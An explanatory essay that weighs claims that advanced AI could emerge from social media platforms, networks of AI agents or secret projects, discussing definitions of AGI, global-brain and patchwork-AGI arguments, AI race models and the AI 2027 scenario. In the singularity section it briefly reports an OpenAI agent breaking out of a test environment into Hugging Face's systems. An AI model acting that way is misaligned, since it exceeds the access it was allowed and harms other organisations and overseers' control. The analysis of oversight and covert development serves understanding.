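# Social Media Platforms and Secret Projects as Possible Starting Points of Advanced AI

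## The claims and the terms they use

Some technologists, futurists and expert panels hold that a social media platform, or a group working in secret, could give rise to very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) before anyone outside had a chance to oversee it. No single text sets out the idea, which is scattered across remarks, essays and recommendations. People who repeat it often switch between the claims that a network could become intelligent by accident, that a company could build such an AI on purpose, that many AI programs could together form something new, and that a laboratory nobody knows about could get there first. Any one of these could be true while the others are false, and evidence for one is usually weak evidence for the others.

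"Very powerful" covers two levels of ability. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that handles new problems across most fields at least as well as people do. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. Neither has an agreed test. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) calls the term AGI "frustratingly nebulous" and defines it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems from 0 to 100% using test batteries that psychologists give to people. Demis Hassabis, who founded Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, prefers to define AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) faults that wording for leaving out physical tasks such as moving about. Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on the definition.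 *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) concludes that the systems researchers tested in 2025 fail the well-educated-adult standard, which requires parity across the whole range of abilities, because they had serious gaps, including in long-term memory, though someone with a looser standard could call the same systems AGI.

### Four different claims

In one version of the claim, advanced AI emerges from a network without anyone intending to build it. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to superhuman intelligence, including the possibility that large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up". For that to happen, the network as a whole would have to solve problems that no member could solve and that nobody had set it. Theory can help to settle whether this is possible and what structure it would take. Measurement is harder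 because a network of clever people will produce clever output anyway, so a tester has to separate what the network adds from what its best members contribute.

A platform company, meaning one that runs a large social media service, might instead build advanced AI deliberately. This is the most straightforward claim and the easiest to check. The company would need the money, chips and staff of a frontier developer, an organisation that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of ability. For the social media part to matter, the platform would also have to give the company something its rivals lack, such as users' posts to train on or advertising income to spend. Evidence for or against the claim can come from the company's financial accounts, court filings and the measured performance of its models.

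The claim about linked programs is that many AI agents on one platform may together do what none could do alone. An agent is a program built on an AI model that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Fortune (2026) reported that Moltbook, a social network for agents, prompted anxiety of this sort in early 2026. A fair test gives the same task to a single agent and to a group, with the same total computing power, and looks for something that only the group achieves. Watching a live platform shows how agents behave outside the laboratory, but the observer has to know who is really posting. Companies built the models underneath these agents deliberately, so only the combination would be unplanned.

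A hidden builder is a company, state or criminal group that develops advanced AI in secret. It would have to reach the frontier without being noticed, but the chips, electricity and scarce specialists that would help it get there also make it harder to hide. Evidence can come from company disclosures, reported thefts, prosecutions, and physical measurements of buildings and power use. Exposing one such project would prove that somebody had tried, but even many fruitless searches would not rule out a successful project that nobody had found.

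Using AI is also different from building it, though the two are easy to confuse. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, found that criminal groups and state-associated attackers use general-purpose AI in their operations. The report also puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Using a chatbot to write malicious code does not bring a gang any closer to developing such a system.

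The claims can overlap, since a platform company could do its most advanced work in secret. That case would need separate evidence for the company's resources and for its concealment.

The word "trigger", which often links a platform or project to advanced AI, is also ambiguous. It can mean that the platform causes something that would not otherwise happen, that it speeds up something already on its way, or that it only hosts something that would otherwise have happened elsewhere. These meanings can be told apart by asking what would change without the platform. A network whose agents all run on other companies' models looks like a host until someone shows that the agents do things there that they would not do elsewhere. Vinge compared the start of superhuman intelligence to an avalanche set off by small things, but he also held that if it can happen, it will. On that view, a small trigger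 affects how superhuman intelligence begins, and perhaps how much damage it does, but not whether it happens.

### How developers make a frontier model

When an AI project is secret, what is hidden is some particular step in making a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides the work into six stages, which overlap in practice. Developers first collect text, images and other data from across the internet, and filter out duplicates and harmful material. In pre-training they run billions or trillions of examples through the model, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons whenever the model makes a mistake. The numbers that record those strengths, called the model weights, make up the trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The computing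 power that such chips supply, both for training a model and for running it, is usually called "compute". Post-training refines the model with further examples and with rewards for good outputs, and developers alternate between this and testing until the model meets their specification. Next they combine the model with other software, such as a chat interface, safety filters, or the memory and tools that turn a model into an agent. Then they deploy it, either to customers and the public or only within their own organisation, which is called internal deployment. After that they monitor and update it.

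Some of these steps are easier for outsiders to see than others. A large pre-training run needs a large number of chips running for weeks. Testing and internal deployment happen on a company's own machines and may leave outsiders nothing to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, especially those used only inside AI companies.

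Developers also differ in what they release. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, while users of a closed model send requests to a system that the developer controls. The difference matters for the hidden builder because a developer cannot recall open weights after releasing them, and people who have them can remove safeguards more easily and work where nobody monitors them.

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, is another short cut. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. This lowers the cost of a capable model and could let a small group avoid a large training run that might reveal its project. But distillation requires a stronger model to copy from, so a group that relies on it alone can catch up with advanced AI that others have built but cannot be the first to build it.

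### Undisclosed work and covert projects

Undisclosed development is lawful work on AI that a company or government does not make public. There is a lot of it, some of it kept private for ordinary reasons such as protecting trade secrets. In 2025 an unreleased experimental OpenAI model solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad at gold-medal level, and outsiders learned of the result without getting access to the model. A developer can also tell officials more than it tells the public. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI spent a week briefing officials in Washington on Astra, a model more powerful than the one it had released in July.

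A covert project is AI development that someone deliberately hides from the authorities or states entitled to know about it. Undisclosed development may be just as secret, but the developer has no duty to report it. Suppose a company uses a new model for its own research and tells no one. This is undisclosed development if no law requires a report, but it is covert if the law requires one and the company conceals the model. A state would also be running a covert project if it had promised to limit its training runs and then trained a model in a data centre it had not declared.

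People who argue that somebody is secretly building superintelligence often point to companies' unreleased models. Those models show that the public sees the most advanced AI late, but they are poor evidence of concealment from governments, which may have been briefed.

### What people mean by "the singularity"

Much of the public argument about when advanced AI begins uses the word "singularity" loosely. On 25 July 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on the podcast *Relentless*, "We are now, like, in the singularity." Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and is now Altman's rival, wrote "We are in the Singularity" on the social network X, in reply to a post about recent advances in AI. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported both remarks, which came days after an OpenAI agent broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another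 company, Hugging Face.

It is hard to say what, on their account, had arrived. For Vinge, the singularity was essentially the creation of greater-than-human intelligence, after which old ways of predicting the future stop working. The futurist Ray Kurzweil, who popularised the term, expects people and computers to merge around 2045. Zahn (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived*, explained it for ABC News as the point where AI can improve itself. Altman had published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity" in June 2025, which Fortune (2025) took as a sign that he expected a slow "takeoff", the AI field's term for the moment AI begins to improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez observes that every new capability can count as a further sign that a gentle singularity has arrived. It is then hard to imagine what would count against it. The scientist Gary Marcus, quoted in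 The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, complained that none of the chief executives making the claim "has actually defined what they mean".

Altman's later words support the complaint. *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (Sanders, 2026) reports that Altman placed humanity "on the eve of the singularity" on a podcast released on 6 December 2026. He had already announced the singularity in July, yet in December he described it as still to come, so his use of the word was not based on a measurement.

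Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter (2026) of the University of Sydney answered the July statement in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. They argue that "singularity" has a precise meaning, which requires machines that repeatedly improve themselves and exceed human intelligence, and that current AI does neither. On self-improvement, they point out that a model's weights are fixed before anyone uses it, so the model that broke into Hugging Face was unchanged by the episode. Making it smarter would take another training run, with new data, tens of thousands of chips and people to start it. On exceeding human intelligence, they deny that people and machines can be ranked on a single scale, because AI far outdoes people at some tasks and fails at others that any child can manage.

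Riemer and Peter's point about fixed weights is a sound objection to the idea of a running program that rewrites itself. It is a weaker objection to a loop that includes the developer, in which one model helps write the code and generate the data for the next. They grant that models already help in this way, but reply that people still initiate the work. That is true, but it makes the difference one of degree, which depends on how much people still do. Vinge's essay also gives them little support, and the term's meaning is less precise than they suggest. The essay describes intelligent entities creating more intelligent ones, which does not require any model to edit its own weights, and its four routes include networks of people and computers.

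The evidence favours the sceptics, at least for now, on how much of the work people still do. The industry calls the complete loop recursive self-improvement, in which AI repeatedly helps to build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. Axios reported in August 2026 that developers had not reached it, and that people still chose the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. The philosopher Nick Bostrom saw only the "first stirrings", and compared current models to a brilliant recruit who is always on the first day of the job, because they do not go on learning. In December, Altman described full recursive self-improvement as a button that nobody had yet pressed, and wanted limits on how fast and how far it could go.

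Even so, advanced AI is no longer just hypothetical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on evidence from before December 2025, listed mathematics requiring novel insight among the things general-purpose AI could not do. By August 2026, OpenAI's Astra had solved or substantially advanced ten long-standing problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. In early December, OpenAI and Anthropic, another frontier developer, disclosed that researchers at each company had found weaknesses in the cryptography that protects the internet, though American security agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Altman pointed to start-ups in which two or three founders work with a huge fleet of agents, which he said was impossible at that scale a year earlier.

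As of the end of 2026, machines that companies built on purpose already do difficult intellectual work, so the "onset" of advanced AI cannot mean the start of such work. A platform or a secret project might still bring about a further step, such as AI that matches people across nearly all fields or that builds its successors without human help.

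## Arguments that a network could become a superintelligence

The idea that a network might become intelligent without anyone planning it is older than social media. *Artificial Intelligence in the World Wide Web* (2001), an essay on the futurist website KurzweilAI.net, called it "neither particularly new nor particularly insightful", though worth examining for what it assumes. Among the main versions of the idea, the older ones count the people who use the network as part of the intelligence, while the most recent could work with AI agents alone.

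### Networks of people

Vinge called his version intelligence amplification. His first premise was that people become in some sense more intelligent whenever they get better at finding and sharing information. He guessed that a PhD with a good workstation could already get top marks in any written intelligence test. His second premise was that connections, bandwidth, archives and computer speed would all keep growing. He concluded from these premises that the Internet might bring on the singularity "before anything else". He also thought this route much easier than pure AI, because human minds already exist and don't have to be designed.

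His evidence was USENET, a worldwide system of online discussion groups. He thought computer systems had become so complicated that they would break down without the help that USENET's "group mind" gave the people who ran them. This benefit is real but modest, since USENET could provide it simply by bringing a question to somebody who knew the answer. The argument also needs the premise that such gains keep adding up until the network can do things that no member could do, however well informed.

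Another part of Vinge's essay gives a reason to doubt that premise. To separate faster thinking from better thinking, he imagined running a dog's mind at very high speed and asked whether a thousand years of doggy living would "add up to any human insight". Similarly, a thousand dogs thinking for a year seem no more likely to discover algebra than one dog thinking for a thousand years. But people, unlike dogs, can write things down and correct one another, and the "global brain" literature builds on that difference.

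The global brain is the idea that people, computers and the links between them could come to work as a single brain for the planet. Francis Heylighen, in *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution*, derives it from a general theory of evolution. He starts from the premise that trial and error accumulates knowledge, as long as something keeps the successes and discards the failures. He adds that agents who share an environment can cooperate without meaning to. An animal that crosses a field flattens the grass, which makes the route easier for the next animal, and eventually a path forms. Biologists call this stigmergy and first described it in social insects such as termites. Heylighen argues that any medium able to store such changes tends to end up coordinating the agents who use it. The Internet stores changes almost perfectly and reaches nearly everyone, so he expects it to become a global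 brain.

He had working examples in ant trails, Google and Wikipedia. Ants leave scent on trails that lead to food, which draws more ants to those trails. Google's early ranking of web pages used links in much the same way, treating each link to a page as a sign of its worth. Wikipedia goes further because its users create something new. A few dozen strangers edit a typical article, and they tend to keep good passages and remove poor ones.

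Heylighen also borrows a mathematical model of world population from Andrey Korotayev and colleagues. It links the number of people, N, to the level of technology, T:

dN/dt = a(bT − N)N  and  dT/dt = cNT

Population (N) grows towards bT, the most that technology (T) can feed. Technology grows faster when there are more people to invent things and more technology to build on. If population stays close to its ceiling, N is roughly bT, and the second equation becomes dT/dt = bcT². A quantity that grows in proportion to its own square reaches infinity at a finite date, which is a mathematical singularity. The model accounts for over 99% of the variation in world population from 500 BC to 1962. After that, families became smaller and the model stopped fitting. Heylighen suggests that the runaway growth has moved from the number of people to "human potential", meaning their health, education and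 wealth, but he admits that this is hard to quantify. The model is weak support for a singularity in human potential, because it stopped fitting population and nobody has measured human potential. Heylighen himself puts little weight on the date it suggests, around 2040.

He also acknowledges the Internet's faults. He writes that a discovery posted online could change the world within days, but will more likely get buried under less relevant material. He argues that the Internet grew too fast for good institutions to develop, and predicts that they will follow. The theory behind this prediction gives little indication of how long they might take.

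Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) treats networks as one of several routes to superintelligence. Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a large number of smaller minds whose joint performance, across many very general fields, vastly exceeds that of any existing thinking system. According to *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to the book, he argues that connected people become more capable when they communicate better, have aligned incentives, suffer fewer bureaucratic failures and find better ways to pool information. With enough of these improvements, a large connected system, possibly the internet, might become superintelligent.

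Bostrom is more guarded about the internet "waking up", which he calls a "seemingly more fanciful idea". In a passage quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Nick Bostrom’s*, he finds it "at least conceivable" that a web-based system with ample computing power, lacking only "one crucial ingredient", could become a superintelligence once it gained that ingredient. If the ingredient were a new AI algorithm from a laboratory, the network would be hosting a superintelligence whose decisive part came from elsewhere.

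In the *SRG 4* discussion, one reader doubted that organisations could become much more intelligent than they already are. Another replied that there is no upper limit to the intelligence of a team of people with better and better AI. Someone responded that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

### Networks of AI agents

Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, has defended the idea that intelligence could emerge from a network for more than two decades. In *World Wide Brain* (2002), he expected the Internet to evolve into a "global Web mind". He now runs SingularityNET, a platform on which AI programs share data and hand work to one another, so he has a commercial interest in the idea. A later version of his argument appears in The Millennium Project's *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), a collection of expert views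 on governing AGI.

Goertzel's main premise is that the components of AGI essentially exist already. They include large language models, systems that reason with explicit symbols, and programs that learn by imitating evolution. He holds that the right combination would have roughly human-level ability. An engineer could put it together, or it could "evolve from a network, of networks, of networks". In the second case, a program that needs help finds another that can give it, pays in cryptocurrency and receives a competency rating.

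The argument is more plausible for an engineered network than for one that nobody designs. Goertzel says that the components must be connected in the right way, and his project, OpenCog Hyperon, is an attempt to design that arrangement. In a network without a designer, the arrangement would have to emerge from payments and ratings. It might, but customers who want invoices processed may never pay for the steps that lead to general intelligence.

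The most developed argument of this kind comes from Google DeepMind. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, call it the patchwork AGI hypothesis. It has four premises:

1. AI agents have patchy abilities. An agent may reason at PhD level on one problem and fail at something trivial, and none can do everything that people can.
2. The gaps differ from agent to agent, because developers give agents different tools and different supporting software.
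3. Businesses will use many cheap specialists, since a frontier model costs too much for most tasks.
4. Common technical standards let agents find one another, pass on tasks and buy the skills they lack.

General ability may therefore appear first in a group of agents, none of which has it alone. Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a group producing a financial report that no member could produce alone. One agent takes charge and sends a second to search for news and company filings. A third extracts the figures from the filings, a fourth writes code to analyse the trends, and the first combines the results.

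A coordinating agent helps but may not be essential, since agents could also trade skills directly. The network might become a superintelligence gradually, or suddenly when somebody introduces a better coordinator. People could also take part, provided the agents set the goals and give them only narrow jobs. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) adopts the hypothesis and concludes that checking each agent for safety can miss dangers in the network as a whole.

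The financial example is weaker than it looks because its agents differ mainly in their tools, and a developer could give all of those tools to one agent. The first premise also becomes weaker as single agents improve. Tomašev and colleagues support it partly by noting that most models at the time could complete only those software tasks that take a person less than three hours. Such limits may not last, and a single system could then reach AGI before a patchwork does.

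### What a social media feed supplies

These arguments depend on much the same four conditions. Members have to divide the work so that each adds something the others lack. The network has to store results so that later work can build on them. Something has to select good results over bad ones. And the members need a common goal, or at least goals close enough that they do not undo one another's work.

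A social media feed is the stream of posts that a platform's software chooses and orders for each user. It allows some division of labour, because users know different things and a hard question may reach somebody who can answer it. But nobody breaks a problem into parts or notices which part is missing, and a hundred people may write the same reply.

A social media platform has a large but poorly organised memory. Old posts usually remain, but new ones push them out of sight, and corrections appear below mistakes instead of replacing them. Unlike a Wikipedia article, a feed has no current version that the next editor can improve.

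A feed most resembles Heylighen's ants in how it selects posts, since likes and shares bring some to many people and leave others unseen. But the ants reinforce a trail because it led to food, while a user can like a post without knowing whether it is true. Software that ranks posts by reactions will spread an attractive mistake as readily as a correct answer.

Users of a social media feed mostly lack a common goal. Heylighen would reply that stigmergy does not need one, because the animals that make a path do not know they are cooperating. But the animals all want to cross the field, while users of a feed want to joke, argue, sell things and keep up with friends. Goertzel's network and the patchwork rely on payment instead of a shared purpose. Whoever wants a job done pays for the result, whereas nobody pays for correct answers on an ordinary feed.

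A platform could supply what is missing by adding shared documents, tests of whether answers work, and rewards for answers that pass. Agents could also keep their own records outside the feed. As a platform adds more of these features, its useful work depends more on them and less on the feed.

### A thousand agents, with and without checking

A simple calculation shows how much checking matters. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and an agent has a one in ten chance of getting each step right, independently of the other steps and the other agents.

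In the first arrangement, a thousand agents each post a complete answer. Each answer has a chance of 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion, of being right. The chance that at least one of the thousand is right is about one in ten million. Better ranking would not help, because almost certainly none of the posts is correct.

In the second arrangement, the same agents form ten groups of a hundred. The first group proposes first steps, a perfect checker picks a correct one, and the second group builds on it. A step fails only if all hundred agents get it wrong, with probability 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. The chance that all ten steps succeed is (1 − 0.9¹⁰⁰)¹⁰, or about 99.97%. The agents are no more capable than in the first arrangement, and they attempt fewer steps in total (1,000 instead of 10,000), although the checking takes extra work.

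Building on earlier work does not help by itself. If each group picked one of its hundred proposals at random, the chance of a correct solution would fall to one in ten billion, the same as for a single agent.

Real checkers also make mistakes. If a checker passes every correct step and a fraction f of the wrong ones, and each group adopts the first proposal that passes, each step is right with a probability of about 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9f).

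| Wrong steps that pass the check | Chance that each step is right | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| None | over 99.99% | 99.97% |
| 1 in 100 | 92% | 42% |
| 1 in 10 | 53% | about 1 in 600 |
| All | 10% | 1 in 10 billion |

Even a checker that catches nine errors out of ten leaves the group with almost no chance of solving a ten-step problem. Likes would be an even worse check wherever wrong answers are as popular as right ones.

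The example favors networks by assuming that somebody can judge each step separately. This is realistic for arithmetic or for code that a computer can run, but much less so for choosing a research question, where years may pass before anyone knows whether the first step was good.

### Objections and replies

Groups spend part of their effort on managing themselves. If each of a thousand agents talked to every other, they would have to maintain 499,500 connections. Tomašev and colleagues reply that software agents communicate far faster than people and that one coordinator could deal with every agent directly, without layers of managers. Using a coordinator removes most of the connections, but the coordinator still has to read what the agents send and tell good work from bad, which decided the result in the calculation above.

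*Superintelligence 5*, another guide from the reading group on Bostrom's book, argues against the need for a group. A single mind with a comparable gain in speed could do anything a collective can do at least as well, because it need not split up the task or pass messages. A group may contain more varied approaches, but one fast mind could try them in turn. This comparison is practical for AI because a developer can spend the same compute on one agent that runs for longer. Tomašev and colleagues reply that specialists are cheaper. That is a good reason to expect many networks of agents, but lower cost alone does not make a network more capable than the best single system.

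Science may be an example of a network that grew without becoming proportionately more productive. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 5*, the commenter Phil Goetz reported that significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of between 1,000 and 10,000 from 1800 to 2000, so that the total hardly changed as the number of scientists soared. He blamed poor organisation, because scientists cannot read or even notice most of what others discover. Other readers thought that earlier scientists had simply solved the easy problems. Goetz's figures rest on lists of notable discoveries and are rough at best. If his explanation is right, a network that sorted and checked results well could be enormously productive, but if his critics are right, even an ideal network would face problems that keep getting harder. The participants knew of no evidence that could settle the disagreement.

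The calculation assumed that agents make mistakes independently, which may not hold for copies of one model. If each step has a one in five chance of hitting a blind spot that all the copies share, the chance of getting through ten steps cannot exceed 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, however many copies there are. The checker may make things worse if it is another copy, because it will tend to approve mistakes it would have made itself. Tomašev and colleagues count copying as an advantage because copies are less likely to have conflicting goals. They may be right, but copies with the same goals can still make the same mistakes. Using models from several developers would help if their training had not left them with the same blind spots. A check that does not rely on a model's judgment, such as running the code, is safer.

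The hardest problem for the argument that a superintelligence could emerge on a platform is that collective patterns do not establish collective ability. Heylighen observes that the web strengthens well-used links much as a brain strengthens well-used connections, but a rumour also spreads further each time somebody repeats it, and nobody thinks a rumour is intelligent. His better argument is that Google and Wikipedia give people something far beyond the capabilities of one individual. This is true, but a library also holds more than any reader knows. If outdoing every individual at something is enough to count as superintelligence, then companies and governments qualify too, and the claim becomes true but uninteresting.

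Tomašev and colleagues set a stricter standard. A patchwork AGI would have to routinely solve tasks, across a broad range of fields, that none of its members could solve alone. This standard tests ability, and a network could fail it. They also suggest watching for stable, high-bandwidth clusters of agents, which might act as "intelligence cores". Such clusters would be worth investigating, but their agents might only be exchanging trivial messages.

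## Models of what secrecy does to AI development

A group building advanced AI usually has rivals, and what it knows about them affects how fast and how carefully it works. Secrecy can hide a project's capabilities, methods, purpose or existence from competitors, governments or the public. Much of the disagreement about whether secrecy makes AI development more dangerous comes from failing to distinguish these cases.

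### A race between two teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes a race in which a team can go faster by taking fewer precautions. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. Each then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

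The number μ measures how much skill matters compared with skipping precautions. If μ is 0.5, skipping every precaution helps a team more than the largest possible advantage in skill. If μ is 4, a skilled team can keep all its precautions and still beat most rivals.

A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, where e is the enmity between the teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and his co-authors look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own. They do this under three assumptions about what the teams know, each of which can be illustrated with two teams.

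**No information.** Neither team knows any capability, even its own. Suppose both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time, and one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing is worth s(1 − e), a difference of se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team would already have won half the time, and in those cases its AI is now ε more likely to fail, an expected loss of ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = μ/(2e). If that is above 1, both teams choose complete safety. With μ = 1 and e = 1, both teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

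**Private information.** Each team knows its own capability x but not its rival's. Suppose each sets its safety at a fraction k of its capability. Weak teams then take fewer precautions than strong ones, which brings the scores closer together, so a small cut ε in safety overtakes more possible rivals than before. The cut raises the chance of winning by ε/((1 − k)μ), and the expected gain is that increase times kxe. The team would have won anyway with probability x/μ, so the expected loss from the added risk is εx/μ. The gain and loss are equal at k = 1/(1 + e). With e = 1, each team's safety is half its capability. The stronger team always wins, and when μ = 1 its capability averages two-thirds. Its safety therefore averages one-third, and the chance of disaster is 67%.

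**Public information.** Each team knows both capabilities, which differ by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the weaker team can overtake it only by choosing safety below s − Δ. This is worth almost s − Δ to the weaker team, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The leader can therefore stay ahead only if its safety is no higher than Δ/e. With e = 1, this limit equals its lead, Δ. Two random capabilities between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average, so the leader's safety also averages a third and the chance of disaster is again 67%.

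The same formulas give these chances of disaster for other values:

| Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Knowing a rival's capability raises the danger when the rival is close. Suppose μ = 1, e = 1, and the teams' capabilities are 0.8 and 0.7. If both teams know this, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.1, and the chance of disaster is 90%. If each knows only its own capability, the leader chooses 0.4, and the chance is 60%. But if the rival's capability is 0.1, the leader chooses 0.7 under public information, and the chance of disaster falls to 30%, while under private information it stays at 60%. Public information is more dangerous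 in most rows of the table because close races are common, whereas private information is very dangerous only when both teams happen to be weak.

More competitors usually raise the chance of disaster. When teams have no information, with e = 1 and μ = 2, going from two teams to five raises it from zero to 60%. But under private information, more teams can be safer when skill matters a great deal. At μ = 10, the chance of disaster is 0.5% with five teams and 1.3% with two, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

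### Which assumptions carry the result

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information increases the risk, but most of this effect comes from whether teams know their own capability, so the finding is not in itself a case for secret projects. A secret project knows its own results and hides them from others, so secrecy moves a race from public to private information. In the table, that move leaves the risk unchanged when e = 1 and μ = 1, lowers it when skill matters more, and raises it when enmity is moderate and μ is low. Armstrong and colleagues defended the no-information case by arguing that AI researchers in 2013 knew their resources but not how hard AI would be. This was reasonable at the time but fits less well now that developers test their models constantly.

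The model also assumes that teams know how many rivals they have, but they could not count a hidden project. Suppose two teams with private information (e = 1, μ = 2) each wrongly believe that five teams are racing. They cut their precautions to suit a five-way race, and the chance of disaster rises from 33% to 73%. If five teams are racing but each believes it has only one rival, the chance is 17%, compared with 67% if they all knew the true number. In this model, then, a project that nobody suspects is less harmful than a false belief that other projects exist.

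Enmity is fixed in the model, but secrecy may well increase it. Armstrong and his co-authors acknowledge in a footnote that secrecy can interfere with building trust. This effect could easily outweigh secrecy's other effects. At μ = 1, two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and full knowledge of each other face a 42% chance of disaster. If hiding their work turned them into complete enemies, the chance would be 67%.

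The model also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *AI arms race* objected that an AI may need some safety to be effective in the real world, which would give teams a selfish reason to take precautions. Halving the speed lost to safety has the same effect as doubling μ, which at e = 1 lowers the risk under private information from 67% to 33%. The same reader suggested adding a government regulator. The lack of one matters because, in the model, secrecy does harm only by affecting what competitors know. In practice, it also hides a project from people who could insist on precautions and have no stake in the race.

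### What each kind of openness changes

Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, distinguishes between kinds of openness, which the race model cannot do. A developer may share its science and code, its safety methods, its capabilities, or its goals and plans, and sharing each has a different effect.

Sharing science and source code spreads existing techniques, and Bostrom expects this to be beneficial in the short run. Later it could make the race closer, because developers with the same algorithms differ mainly in computing power and data. In the race model, this lowers μ. Bostrom gives two examples of how a smaller lead could make safety harder. If making an AI controllable takes six months after everything else is finished, a developer with a close rival may be unable to wait. If a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, a developer without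 much of a lead may be unable to accept the handicap.

Openness also has a benefit, because one small group is less likely to monopolise advanced AI if many developers are near the frontier. Viktoriya Krakovna, an AI safety researcher, wrote in response to the same debate that many people are "justifiably afraid" of concentrating the power to create AGI (Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*). But open science can also help an obscure group. If nobody shares anything, a project has to make every discovery itself, which strongly favours large organisations, but if everyone shares and only one last idea is missing, a small group's chance of finding it first is roughly proportional to its size. A hidden project with few staff is therefore more plausible when research is open, provided that it does not need a great many chips.

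Bostrom's reasoning extends to model weights, though he was not writing about them. A rival with published code still needs chips and data to train a model, but with published weights it has the trained model already. A small group could therefore start from another developer's frontier model, though it would still need chips to go beyond it. Published weights also allow outsiders to examine a model directly. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, treats it as unsettled whether open models make oversight easier or harder, and whether they spread power more evenly across the industry.

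Bostrom calls openness about safety methods "unambiguously good", as long as it does not give away much else. Sharing them makes precautions easier for everyone, which in the race model is equivalent to raising μ. Outsiders may be especially useful in safety research, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether an AI is safe than about whether it works.

Bostrom also generally favors openness about goals and plans, because competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to put speed before safety, which amounts to lowering e. Openness about capabilities has more mixed effects. It gives governments and the public time to prepare, and helps a government see when it might need to take over a project, but it also lets competitors see how close they are.

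A developer might try to get the benefits of both openness and secrecy by sharing its early research and keeping later work secret. Bostrom thinks this could work, since early findings would have spread anyway. But if the developer can withdraw its promise of openness, rivals have little reason to trust that it will share the final result.

A project can therefore be partly secret. A developer could keep its code and weights secret but publish its safety methods, goals and plans, and tell a government what its models can do. Competitors could not then compare capabilities, which lowers the risk in most rows of the table above, but the danger from each team knowing its own capability would remain. This would also do little to stop the developer from pulling far ahead.

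### How a hidden project could pull far ahead

In the race model, each team's capability is fixed. But if AI can do AI research, a team that is slightly ahead can use its AI to get further ahead, and may prefer not to sell it. *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes this month by month at a fictional American company, OpenBrain.

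The scenario measures the effect with a progress multiplier. A multiplier of 3 means that a company makes as much progress on its algorithms in one week as it would make in three weeks without AI. The steps are these:

1. In early 2026 OpenBrain uses a model called Agent-1 in its own research, and the multiplier is 1.5.
2. In January 2027 Agent-2 triples the pace. OpenBrain keeps it in-house, officially because it is dangerous, though the company mainly wants it for research.
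3. In March Agent-3 outperforms the best human programmers. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, yet the multiplier reaches only 4, because writing code was never the only thing that took time. By June it is 10.
4. By September 300,000 copies of Agent-4 think about 50 times as fast as people, and the company makes a year's progress on algorithms every week.

A short lead in time then becomes a large lead in ability. In August the Chinese project in the story is two months behind OpenBrain, and its AI speeds up progress on algorithms to 10 times the normal pace, compared with 25 times for OpenBrain. At OpenBrain's pace, two months is equivalent to about four years of ordinary progress. The Chinese project cannot close the gap by working equally hard, because its AI helps it less.

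In the scenario, the public learns of Agent-4 in October, when somebody leaks an internal memo. Britain's AI safety institute doesn't know about it either, because OpenBrain promised to share models before "deployment" and defined the word to exclude its own use. But a few dozen American officials and some Chinese spies know about Agent-2 from the start, and the spies steal its weights in February. So even in a story about a runaway lead, secrecy keeps information from the public and allied governments but not from the most determined rival.

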